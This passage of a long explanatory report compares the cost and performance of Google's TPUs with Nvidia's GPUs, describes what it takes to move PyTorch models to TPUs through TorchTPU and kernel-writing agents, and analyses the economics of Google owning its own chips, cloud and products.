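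Ironwood's peak speed and memory bandwidth are roughly 8% below GB200's, but it costs Google 44% less, so Google pays much less per useful operation at equal model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Assuming 40% MFU on Ironwood and 30% on GB300, Patel and colleagues estimate that Google saves 62% per useful operation and Anthropic saves 52%. With GB300 still at 30%, Google would break even at about 15% MFU on Ironwood.

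### Tests on older TPUs

Most public measurements involve two older chips, TPU v5p and v6e (Trillium). These measurements disagree about which system is cheaper, largely because they use different rental prices.

In *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU*, Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026) adapted a Google model with 31 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. They ran the training on four TPU v5p chips and on two of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, from the generation before Blackwell, with one pass through about 10,000 examples on each system. The four TPUs took 3.34 hours at a total of $16.80 an hour, or $56.11. The two GPUs took 5.39 hours at a total of $22.12 an hour, or $119.23. The GPU run cost 2.12 times as much as the TPU run.

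Each H100 was faster than each TPU. The four TPUs processed 763 tokens a second, or 191 per chip, and the two H100s processed 486, or 243 per chip. The TPUs still did the work for less money because Google's list price was $4.20 an hour for a v5p and $11.06 for an H100. Kishnani and colleagues chose the configurations to cost about the same on Google's cloud, so the unequal chip counts are reasonable, but the result holds only for Google's prices. *TPU vs GPU*, an undated blog post by Trelis, used an H100 price of $2.99 an hour. At that price, the same GPU run would have cost about $32, well below the $56 for the TPUs.

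The GPUs also ran in eager mode, in which the software starts each operation separately. Kishnani and colleagues turned off the compiler that would have combined operations because it did not work well with the model's attention layers. The TPUs ran fully compiled code. Some of the TPU's 1.61-fold speed lead may therefore come from GPU software that a specialist could have improved.

The study's overall claim needs a correction. Its text gives a 1.82-fold cost advantage for one training run plus "a day" of serving, but its own table gives that ratio for training plus one hour:

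| Serving time after training | TPU total | GPU total | GPU cost ÷ TPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $77.63 | $141.35 | 1.82 |
| 8 hours | $228.27 | $296.19 | 1.30 |
| 24 hours | $572.59 | $650.11 | 1.14 |

The saving from cheaper training becomes a smaller share of the total cost the longer the serving machines run, because the two machines, eight v6e chips and two H100s, cost almost the same per hour.

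These totals also leave out how much text each machine produces. With prompts of 512 tokens, the TPUs generated up to 1,403 tokens a second and the GPUs 1,490. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, the TPUs generated 1,206 and the GPUs 728. At that length, a million output tokens cost $4.95 on the TPUs and $8.44 on the GPUs. But the TPUs' lead in speed didn't grow steadily with prompt length. It was 66% at 4,096 tokens, 7% at 8,192 and 45% at about 16,000. Each run had only 30 prompts, so chance may have affected the results. According to the results table, the TPU software also stored the KV cache in 8-bit numbers and the GPU software in 16-bit ones. This difference, which is a software setting and not a property of the hardware, let the TPUs hold twice as much text in the same amount of memory.

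Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November 2025. It divided each system's rental price by the number of tokens the system could produce when running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and giving every user 30 tokens a second. According to AIgazine's *NVIDIA widens 5x cost advantage*, a million tokens cost $1.06 on the H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on TPU v6e, which was nearly five times as expensive as the H100.

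Patel and colleagues rejected the comparison for two reasons. First, Artificial Analysis used vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, whose TPU version was only a couple of months old, while Google and Anthropic use their own, better optimised software. Second, the test used the list price of $2.70 per chip-hour, and Patel and colleagues write that no major customer pays close to that.

At the measured speed, the v6e would have needed a 79% discount from its list price, to about $0.56 an hour, to match the H100's cost for the same work. Patel and colleagues don't say what large customers pay.

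Trelis's small test also found GPUs cheaper, as Artificial Analysis's did. With eight simultaneous requests, a million tokens cost $2.85 on eight v6e chips and $0.74 on two H100s, or 3.9 times as much on the TPUs. The costs and hourly prices imply that the eight TPUs produced about 94% as many tokens as the two GPUs. Kishnani and colleagues' short-prompt result gives the same percentage. At $2.99 an hour per H100, serving short prompts in their test would have cost 3.8 times as much on the TPUs as on the GPUs.

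The two tests therefore agree that eight v6e chips with public software do about as much work as two H100s, even though one test makes TPUs look competitive and the other makes them look hopeless. A customer who pays about $11 an hour for an H100 and $2.70 for a v6e would spend about the same on either system, while one who can rent the H100 for $3 would spend much less on H100s, at least for short prompts. Kishnani and colleagues ran their test more than half a year after SemiAnalysis had blamed immature software for v6e's results, which somewhat weakens that explanation, although the two tests used different models.

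*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examines utilisation in more detail but gives no costs. It compares TPU v6e with Nvidia's A100, using detailed timing records from a university-led benchmark. A step in the table is one round of training or one step of generating text.

| Task | A100's MFU | v6e's MFU | v6e's speed per step relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3-4B | 16.9% | 36.3% | 2.0 times |
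| Inference, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 times |
| Inference, DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5.2% | 22.6% | 0.11 times |
| Training, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 50.9% | 3.0 times |
| Training, DeepSeek-V3-16B | 4.9% | 7.8% | 39.9 times |

The A100 came out in 2020 and the v6e in 2024, so the table can't show whether TPUs beat GPUs of their own generation. The MFU columns aren't comparable with each other either. Ding and colleagues divide a GPU's useful arithmetic by the length of the whole step, but a TPU's only by the time the chip spent running operations that perform such arithmetic. Waiting therefore lowers only the GPU's MFU, which helps explain why the TPU in the third row has more than four times the MFU but takes nine times as long.

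The 39.9-fold lead in the last row mostly reflects the network. The A100s spent 93% of the recorded time on communication, and their supercomputer had only four GPUs in each fast-linked group. Tuning also matters a great deal, and the averages in the table include poorly tuned runs. When Ding and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 16 A100s, the best step time was 1.50 seconds with the training program TorchTitan and 0.44 seconds with another program, Megatron-LM. This 3.4-fold difference on identical hardware is larger than the TPU's average lead on the same model.

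### First results for Ironwood

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis published the first third-party inference results for Ironwood on InferenceX, its public benchmark. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, Blackwell GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU servers instead of 72-GPU racks. All three chips ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit numbers. The prompts were about 8,000 tokens long and the answers about 1,000.

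| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens/s per chip at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that load | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

The costs are for a large AI company that buys its chips. Ironwood's lead over B200 is 8% to 19% in the first two rows, but B200 is slightly cheaper at a median response time of about 30 seconds. The headline result, "up to 50%" better performance per dollar, comes from the heavily loaded case in the last two rows, where Ironwood produces 50.4% more tokens per dollar than B200, making each token about a third cheaper. The user waits longer for the answer to begin in this case.

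Most of this advantage comes from the price. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* gives an hourly cost of $1.73 for a B200. Ironwood produces 50.4% more tokens per dollar but only 5% more tokens per second, so it must cost a buyer about $1.21 an hour. At most other settings an Ironwood chip is slower than its rivals, but its lower hourly cost makes up for the slower speed.

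The test also used a model that suits the TPU. Google's engineers spent hundreds of hours on the software, starting with Qwen3.5. Ibarra and colleagues explain that other models fit the chip's 256-wide arrays less well. If a model's attention uses blocks 64 numbers wide, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss, those multiplications can use at most a quarter of the array. Nvidia's smaller Tensor Cores lose very little on such models. Ibarra and colleagues think it rational for Google to start with models that fit, but until it has optimised several others, the Qwen3.5 result is closer to a good case than an average one.

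All three chips ran without two common methods of speeding up inference. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once, so the large model reads its weights from memory less often. In disaggregated serving, some chips process prompts while others generate answers, so the operator can tune each group for its task. Google has used this second method for Gemini for years but had not finished a version for outside customers.

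Nvidia's customers can already use disaggregated serving, and on a GB300 rack it changes the ranking. Ibarra and colleagues found that GB300 with disaggregated serving delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood without it at medium response times. At very short and very long response times, the two were close. This comparison used Google's own cost for Ironwood, $1.03 an hour. At the $1.21 that a buyer pays, GB300's lead at medium response times would be about 50%. Ibarra and colleagues expect Ironwood to catch up within months of getting disaggregated serving.

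Nvidia also stays ahead when its GPUs use 4-bit numbers, although this makes the answers somewhat worse. Ibarra and colleagues expect the TPU 8i, which has 4-bit hardware, to compete with Vera Rubin, but their article includes no measurements of the TPU 8i.

### Vera Rubin against Ironwood

The cloud company CoreWeave reported the first measurements of Vera Rubin in July 2026. It said Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 at the same speed for each user. Nvidia is an investor in CoreWeave, and SemiAnalysis has not verified the measurements.

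In their July analysis, Ibarra and colleagues point out that the tenfold figure compares Rubin with GB200 as it performed in 2025, before a year of software improvements. They compared CoreWeave's results with their own July 2026 measurements of GB200 and GB300, and included the cost. A Rubin GPU costs its owner about $3.57 an hour, a GB300 $2.36 and a GB200 $1.84. For users who receive up to 100 tokens a second, GB200's tokens cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's. At 200 to 250 tokens a second they cost three times as much, and at 350 only Rubin could serve the model.

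The workload was DeepSeek R1, an older model, run in 4-bit numbers on a pre-production rack. Combining these ratios with Ironwood's lead over B200 wouldn't show how Rubin compares with Ironwood, because the model, number format and serving methods all differ.

The table updates the earlier training calculation with the 2026 hourly costs. It keeps SemiAnalysis's assumptions of 40% MFU for Ironwood and 30% for Nvidia, and uses peak 8-bit throughput for every chip.

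| Chip and cost basis | Hourly cost | Cost per useful PFLOP/s-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, Google's own cost | $1.03 | $0.56 |
| Ironwood, bought by a large AI company | $1.21 | $0.66 |
| Ironwood, rented by Anthropic (2025 estimate) | $1.60 | $0.87 |
| GB200, owned | $1.84 | $1.23 |
| GB300, owned | $2.36 | $1.57 |
| Vera Rubin, owned | $3.57 | $0.68 |

On these figures, Rubin now costs about the same as an Ironwood that an AI company buys, and about 22% less than one that Anthropic rents. Ironwood is still cheaper than Rubin for Google's own work. If both chips ran at 30% MFU, though, a purchased Ironwood would cost $0.87 per useful PFLOP/s-hour and Google's own would cost $0.74, which would make Rubin the cheapest in the table. A purchased Ironwood costs about $0.16 an hour per TB/s of memory bandwidth. Rubin costs the same if it reaches the 22 TB/s in its launch specification, but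 $0.19 at the 19.2 TB/s that Nvidia has listed since.

Rubin's 30% MFU is a guess, since no one has published a figure for training, and software for a new chip usually takes time to mature. The rental price for Ironwood is a year old and includes Google's profit, while the costs for Nvidia's chips assume that the user owns them. Still, the 52% saving from November 2025 compares Ironwood with Nvidia's previous generation, so it isn't evidence of a lasting advantage of TPUs over GPUs.

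MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules, would be the natural way to answer the question, but Google has largely stayed away from its inference tests. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google entered TPU v6e in version 5.0, published in April 2025, and no TPU in the next two rounds. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* also notes that Ironwood was absent from version 6.0, and adds that even the companies that took part are hard to compare because they chose different models and numbers of chips.

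Nvidia's results therefore mainly compare its own generations. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Vera Rubin delivered up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300 in the September 2026 inference test (version 6.1). At SemiAnalysis's hourly costs, that would be up to 2.4 times as much work per dollar. In the June 2026 training round, GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 with the same number of GPUs, although their peak 8-bit speeds are equal. The 8-bit calculation therefore undervalues GB300, and so Nvidia, in the comparison.

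### Which workloads favour which system

Ironwood does best on large, steady jobs that use 8-bit numbers and that a skilled team can tune. Google's and Anthropic's training and serving both fit this description. In inference, Ironwood's advantage is largest when the operator can keep many conversations going at once and users don't mind waiting several seconds. A company that processes millions of documents overnight can accept that delay more easily than one that runs a voice assistant.

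Nvidia's GPUs suit developers who use 4-bit numbers, need very fast replies or want to switch often between models. Rubin's lead over older GPUs is greatest when each user gets fast output, which matters to programmers waiting for a coding agent. Nvidia's GPUs are also the safer choice for models whose dimensions don't fit the TPU's large arrays.

Smaller customers also can't look up what an Ironwood costs. Spheron's *Google TPU v7 Ironwood vs NVIDIA B200 inference cost* found no public price in July 2026, only negotiated deals. (Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in the comparison.) Patel and colleagues place Anthropic's $1.60 at the low end of the prices they have heard. At equal MFU in 8-bit training, an Ironwood that costs more than about $1.70 an hour is a worse deal than a GB200 at its owner's cost of $1.84. A customer without compiler experts may reach a lower MFU on the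 TPU and would then need a larger discount.

The biggest gap in the evidence is in training. The 52% saving depends on Ironwood reaching an MFU of 40% in training, which no public test has confirmed, and the InferenceX results cover only inference. Nobody has published the cost of training the same large model on Ironwood and on Blackwell, with experts tuning both. No third party has published results for the TPU 8t or 8i, or compared any TPU with Rubin.

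The cost of running agents is the other large unknown. An agent may call the model hundreds of times in one task and resend a growing history each time, so its cost depends heavily on how well the system stores and reuses the KV cache. The Ironwood test used random prompts that shared no text, so it did not measure this reuse. SemiAnalysis has announced a test of TPUs on agent workloads, but its September results don't include one.

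## How hard is it to move AI software from GPUs to TPUs?

Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's GPUs. Until October 2026, moving a typical model to TPUs meant changing how it ran, how it divided its work among chips and how engineers debugged it. TorchTPU, which Google released that month as open-source software, lets many models run on a TPU after a one-word change. Making them run fast can still take weeks of specialist work.

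### From a line of Python to the chip

A researcher writes a model in a framework, a library that supplies the standard parts of neural networks and calculates how to adjust the weights in training. The most popular framework is PyTorch, which Meta created in 2016. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) cites estimates that more than 85% of AI applications use PyTorch. Google's own framework, JAX, has long had the best support on TPUs.

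The chip runs kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation such as a matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer of a model multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. PyTorch's default, eager mode, runs these steps as three separate kernels, one after another. If the result contains 100 million numbers of 2 bytes each, the first kernel writes 200 megabytes to memory, and the second and third each read 200 megabytes and write 200 more, for a total of 1,000 megabytes of reads and writes. A compiler that receives all three steps in advance can fuse them into one kernel, which writes only the final 200 megabytes.

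XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs, relies heavily on such fusion. It works best when the whole computation (the "graph") and the size of every array are specified beforehand. When the code it generates is too slow, engineers write kernels by hand.

| Layer | Usual choice on Nvidia's GPUs | Usual choice on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | JAX, or PyTorch through TorchTPU |
| Compiler | TorchInductor with Triton | XLA |
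| Hand-written kernels | CUDA, Triton | Pallas |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | libtpu |

CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing kernels, together with the compilers, libraries and debugging tools around it. The libraries include cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, cuDNN for neural networks and NCCL for communication between GPUs. Most PyTorch users never write CUDA code, but their programs use it at almost every step when they run on an Nvidia GPU.

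Developers have been writing CUDA code since 2006, and much of it is hard to translate. A CUDA kernel divides its work among thousands of threads and places data in the small, fast memory of each streaming multiprocessor. A TPU has no equivalent processors, so an engineer usually has to redesign the kernel. A company that leaves CUDA also loses well-tested libraries and other users' solutions to common problems.

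Nvidia's many users also attract more software support. Ibarra and colleagues write that release-day support for new models in vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving models, is concentrated on Nvidia. Anyone who wants to run the newest open model immediately therefore has a reason to stay with Nvidia.

### Moving a model before TorchTPU

In 2024, the main option for moving a PyTorch language model from GPUs to TPUs was PyTorch/XLA, which Google had introduced in 2020. PyTorch/XLA recorded each operation in the program without running it and returned a placeholder. Once the program needed an actual number, XLA compiled the operations recorded so far and ran them on the TPU.

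This delay made debugging harder. Printing an intermediate result forced the software to compile and run an unfinished graph, and an error could appear long after the line that caused it. Each new array size also required a new compilation. Texts of 900, 950 and 1,010 tokens could require three compilations, so engineers would pad them all to a common length, such as 1,024 tokens. About 7% of the tokens processed would then be padding. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) adds that developers had to mark which regions of their code XLA should compile.

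Next, the team had to divide the model among the chips. On GPUs it would probably have used FSDP, a PyTorch tool that stores a share of the weights on each chip and collects them when a layer needs them. Patel and colleagues write that PyTorch/XLA had its own tools and did not support the standard ones, so the team would have had to rewrite this part. PyTorch/XLA also required every process to run the same code. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training program in which one process does extra logging. Developers had to find and remove such differences. If the model used custom CUDA kernels, the team also had to write replacements in Pallas, Google's language for TPU kernels.

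According to Patel and colleagues, a few teams in Meta's research laboratory used PyTorch/XLA heavily from 2020 to 2023, but it did not spread through the company, and Meta cancelled its TPU contracts. The alternative was to rewrite models in JAX, which worked better on TPUs but required a team to leave PyTorch or maintain two versions.

### What TorchTPU changes

Google started TorchTPU in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team. Patel and colleagues attribute the project mainly to Meta's renewed interest in buying TPUs and its unwillingness to move to JAX.

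The team in the example can now replace "cuda" with "tpu" in its code and run the model eagerly, as it would on a GPU. FSDP works, and one process can do extra logging. To run the model faster, the team can call PyTorch's standard compile function, which captures the graph and passes it to XLA. TorchTPU also has a mode that fuses operations while the program runs. Basile and colleagues report that this mode is 50% to more than 100% faster than running operations one by one.

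Simpson reports that Google ran the 5,000 most downloaded models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without modifying them. This is good evidence of compatibility but little evidence of speed. Wheatley says the move takes a few configuration changes and no rewriting of the underlying code. But Simpson warns that the one-word change alone can't deliver peak performance, because a model's array sizes and operations may suit GPUs better.

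Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, often leaves most of the TPU's array unused because it works on blocks only 64 numbers wide. Designers can choose a wider block for a new model, but the width is hard to change in a finished model because it determines the shape of the trained weights.

Custom CUDA kernels also still need replacements. Developers can write new ones in Helion, a language that works for both GPUs and TPUs, but Helion doesn't convert existing CUDA code. Arrays that change size are still a problem, though a smaller one, because they can cause repeated compilation. Basile and colleagues listed repeated compilation as unsolved in April 2026, and Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU* now describes a way to reduce it by setting limits on the sizes in advance.

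TorchTPU is open source, but it depends on libtpu, the library that handles compilation, communication between chips and execution on the TPU. PyPI's *libtpu* page offers only prebuilt files, without source code. Patel and colleagues complained in November 2025 that the closed compiler and runtime, along with poor documentation, left even advanced users unable to tell why their code failed. Google also kept MegaScale, its software for training across several pods, closed at that time. An engineer can now trace a fault through PyTorch and TorchTPU, but may still need Google's help once the trace reaches libtpu. Nvidia's cuBLAS and cuDNN are also closed, though they have far more users to find and report faults.

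### Why GPU methods ran poorly on TPUs

vLLM's experience on TPUs shows that changing frameworks and changing chips are separate problems. Its second TPU version automatically translated PyTorch models into JAX, and according to vLLM's announcement of that version, the translated models ran about as fast as simple rewrites in JAX. Redesigning the model code for the TPU brought larger gains.

The memory for the KV cache was one part that needed redesigning. Suppose a server has three conversations of 100, 900 and 3,000 tokens, and each may grow to 4,000. Reserving the maximum for each would take 12,000 places. On GPUs, vLLM instead divides memory into small pages and gives each conversation only as many as it needs. With 16 tokens per page, the three conversations occupy 252 pages, or 4,032 places. The pages can be anywhere in memory, and a table records their addresses.

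A GPU handles such scattered addresses well, but the TPU's main computing unit loads data in blocks of 512 bytes. The conversations also differ in length, while XLA works best with fixed sizes.

*Ragged Paged Attention* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's solution, a special attention kernel. The kernel fetches data for the next conversation while the chip computes attention for the current one. It also writes new entries to the cache during the computation, whereas an earlier version did one after the other. The software compiles separate variants of the kernel for reading prompts, generating answers and mixtures of both. According to vLLM's announcement, this version increased throughput by about 10% over its predecessor on TPU v6e.

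Mixture-of-experts models caused a different problem. Suppose four tokens need experts 3, 1, 3 and 2. The usual GPU method sorts the tokens by expert, into the order 1, 2, 3, 3. It then sends them to the chips that hold the experts, multiplies them by the experts' weights and returns the results. Patel and colleagues say this ran poorly on TPUs because sorting is slow there and the kernel could not communicate and compute at the same time.

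Google's engineers replaced these steps with a single fused kernel. It sends the tokens for one expert per chip at a time, which makes the sort unnecessary, and it sends tokens and returns results at the same time. One of the engineers reported that it was three to four times as fast as the existing kernels.

That figure compares two TPU kernels, not a TPU with a GPU, and it covers only the model's expert layers. If those layers had taken half of the total time, the whole model would become 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast.

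Later work used the TPU's strength in multiplication to avoid its weakness in moving data. Multiplying by a matrix of zeros and ones can reorder a list:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\\c\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}b\\c\\a\end{pmatrix}$$

Most of these multiplications are by zero, but for small batches the TPU does them faster than it can rearrange the data directly. Ibarra and colleagues report that this raised throughput by 7.3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Much of the tuning in their article produced gains of this size, and each gain required someone to understand both the model and the chip.

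### Who can afford to switch

The cost of adapting a model to TPUs is largely fixed, while the savings grow with the amount of computing. If TPUs cut computing costs by 20%, a company that spends $1 million a year on computing saves $200,000, which may not pay for one experienced kernel engineer. A company that spends $100 million saves $20 million, enough to pay for a whole team.

Anthropic is far above that level. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, so a saving of 1% would be worth $56 million a quarter. Its stock market prospectus describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or AMD GPUs. Anthropic says the layer took "years of significant investment to build". This is plausible, though a company selling shares has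 reason to stress how hard its technology is to copy. The layer can send a job only to chips that already run the model well, so Anthropic must also maintain good kernels for each type of chip.

Small users depend on libraries that others have adapted for TPUs. LMSYS (2026) reported in July that SGLang could already run several major model families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, on TPUs through JAX. Both SGLang and vLLM now have TorchTPU versions. Google Cloud lists support for speculative decoding and disaggregated serving, the two methods missing from September's Ironwood test, but gives no speeds for them.

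If these libraries aren't well tuned for a model, the work required to move it depends on its dimensions. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model whose dimensions suit the TPU needs weeks of tuning. One whose dimensions don't suit the TPU needs new kernels to match GPU performance, and a small company would usually have to wait for Google or an open-source project to write them.

TorchTPU also makes it easier to move back to GPUs. A team that keeps its model in ordinary PyTorch can do so by changing the device name back, but any Pallas kernels it has written will not carry over.

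### Can coding agents do the work?

If AI agents can write and translate kernels cheaply, CUDA's large stock of code matters less. Writing kernels is a promising task for agents because a computer can check much of the result. An agent can write a kernel, compile it, compare its output with a known answer, time it and try again.

Google has built such a system, described in *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Separate agents plan, write, debug, test and time TPU kernels. They can work step by step with an engineer or on their own, and a third mode searches through many alternative designs. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 50 kernel tasks and on workloads from open models.

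Some of the tuning that Google's engineers did by hand would suit this approach. In one case, an attention kernel was processing blocks of about 16,000 tokens at a time, which left little room to fetch the next data in advance. They reduced the blocks to about 4,000 tokens, which raised the speed of a small model by almost half, from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens a second. An agent could find such a setting by trying different sizes and timing each one.

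Google also offers a preview of an agent suite that works with coding assistants such as Claude Code. One agent adapts models and replaces operations that the TPU doesn't support, then compares each layer's output with that of the same model on a CPU. Another writes Pallas kernels within a limited number of attempts. Google says it built the suite because general-purpose assistants often lack current knowledge of TPUs and suggest invalid settings. The suite focuses on language model inference on TPU v6e and Ironwood, and a person has to approve every command it runs on the TPU. Google's documentation gives no success rate or estimate of the engineering time saved.

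Google's engineers spent hundreds of hours preparing Qwen3.5 for the September test, which is the strongest evidence that agents had not yet removed the barrier. Later models should take less time because engineers can reuse much of that work.

Agents that write good TPU kernels can also write good CUDA kernels. They may therefore make it cheaper to move from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs while improving the GPU software that TPUs compete with.

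## What does a developer gain by owning its chips, cloud and products?

A developer that owns its chips, cloud and products pays profit margins to fewer suppliers and can design its chips and models together. It also has more uses for idle machines and can offer each new model to people who already use its products. Google comes closest to owning all three, and the benefits show mainly in its costs and its reach. They are harder to see in the quality of its models, since Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent most of their computing, held the top two places on a leading index of model ability in November 2026.

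### The supplier's markup

Double marginalisation occurs when two firms in a supply chain each add a profit margin to the same product. Suppose it costs a chip company $20 to supply a unit of computing, and a developer turns each unit into an AI service at no further cost. Customers will buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q.

If one firm owns both stages, it earns

$$(P-20)\,Q=(80-Q)\,Q$$

This is highest at 40 units, which the firm sells for $60 each, for a profit of $1,600.

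Now suppose that the two stages belong to separate monopolists. The chip company charges a price w, which the developer treats as its cost. The developer earns (100 − Q − w)Q, so its best choice is to buy (100 − w)/2 units. The chip company can foresee this, so it picks the w that maximises

$$(w-20)\times\frac{100-w}{2}$$

The answer is $60. The developer then buys only 20 units and sells them at $80.

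| Arrangement | Chip price | Final price | Units sold | Chip company's profit | Developer's profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated firm | None | $60 | 40 | Combined | Combined | $1,600 |
| Two monopolists | $60 | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Supplier with a small markup | $30 | $65 | 35 | $350 | $1,225 | $1,575 |

The two monopolists together earn $400 less than the integrated firm, and customers pay a higher price and buy half as much. The developer keeps its price high because it ignores the profit the chip company would make on extra sales.

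Google's position resembles the last row because Broadcom charges it a smaller margin than Nvidia would, though TSMC and the memory makers add their own margins before that. In this example, a small markup reduces total profit only slightly. At a chip price of $30, total profit is within 2% of the integrated firm's.

Separate companies can also avoid much of the loss with a better contract. If the chip company charged $20 a unit plus a fixed fee of $1,000, the developer would sell 40 units at $60 and keep $600 after the fee. Both would earn more than they do as separate monopolists when the chip company charges only a unit price. Competition among developers has a similar effect. If developers undercut each other until they sell at cost, only the chip company earns a margin, and the final price is again $60. The textbook loss is therefore an upper limit for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic,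 which face rivals and negotiate contracts worth billions.

A shortage of chips changes the result more. If the factories could make only enough chips for 20 units, the integrated firm would also charge $80 and earn $1,200, as much as the two separate firms together. Customers would gain nothing from integration, and the owner would keep the $800 that would otherwise go to its supplier.

Scarcity also raises the true cost of Google's own computing. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that an Ironwood chip cost Google about $1.28 an hour to own and that Anthropic would pay $1.60 an hour to rent one. If Anthropic would rent another chip, Google loses $1.60 in rent for each hour it uses that chip for Gemini instead. A Gemini project worth $1.40 an hour would look profitable in the accounts but leave Google 20 cents an hour worse off than if it had rented out the chip. The 32-cent difference between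 the rent and the cost of ownership is a gain from owning chips, and Google can collect it even without a good model of its own.

### Joint design, supply and idle machines

A company that plans its chips and models together can fit each to the other. For example, Google's TPUs have SparseCores, which suit recommendation systems like YouTube's, and its model designers can choose dimensions that fill the chip's arrays. A company that buys GPUs can also fit its models to the chip, but only Nvidia's largest customers have much chance of influencing the design of the next one.

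Google also uses AI to design chips. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained a system to arrange the large blocks of a chip (*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, 2021). The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, places one block at a time and gets a score at the end that rewards short wiring and little congestion. Google says it has used AlphaChip on several generations of TPU. Researchers dispute how much it helps. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that conventional software usually did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the team had skipped AlphaChip's training on earlier chips and used too little computing power.

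A later system, AlphaEvolve, uses Gemini to propose and test changes to computer code. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Only the circuit change required control over the chip, since Anthropic's engineers can tune TPU kernels too.

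Ownership makes supply more predictable but doesn't guarantee it. Google doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to decide how many GPUs each customer gets, and it can plan its data centres around a chip whose size, power needs and delivery date it knows years ahead. It still needs its partners to secure enough TSMC capacity and memory.

A company with many products can also keep its chips busier. Suppose a chatbot needs all of its developer's chips for 12 hours a day and 40% of them for the other 12, so that the developer uses 70% of them on average. If each chip costs $1.28 an hour, an hour of useful work costs $1.83 (1.28 ÷ 0.7). A company that fills the quiet hours with other work lowers the cost to $1.28. Processing videos, testing small models and generating training data suit those hours because they can wait and can stop at short notice. A large training run is poorly suited because it needs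 the same thousands of chips for weeks.

Any large cloud can keep its chips in use for more of the day by combining customers with different busy hours. Google also controls several of the workloads itself, so it can decide which of them waits. It can move older TPUs from training to less demanding services, while a developer with only one product may have no use for older chips.

### Google's full stack in figures

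Google trains Gemini on its own chips and uses the same models in Search, its cloud and the Gemini app. This spreads the cost of research over several businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $7.7 billion on shared AI research in the third quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

The cloud division gains by renting out the chips and by selling other services to customers who came for Gemini. Kurian told investors that a company that builds an AI agent also needs computing for the agent's tasks, storage for its memories and a database for the information it works with. According to Haranas, Kurian also said that customers who already used Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies, in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later.

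| Alphabet, third quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $102.3 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Google Cloud revenue | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Google Cloud operating income | $3.6 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Capital spending | $24 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Text processed through Google's model APIs, tokens per minute | 7 billion | nearly 32 billion |

Google Cloud's operating margin rose from about 24% to 36.2%. Cheaper computing may have contributed, but Alphabet doesn't publish a separate profit for TPUs, and the division also sells ordinary software and storage. The cost of new equipment also lowers operating income only gradually. If Alphabet spread the quarter's $51.4 billion of spending evenly over six years, its expenses would rise by $2.1 billion a quarter.

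Cash flow shows the burden sooner. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the quarter. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending, so operations brought in about $42.3 billion, and Alphabet spent 22% more than that on buildings and equipment. In June it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion worth to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway.

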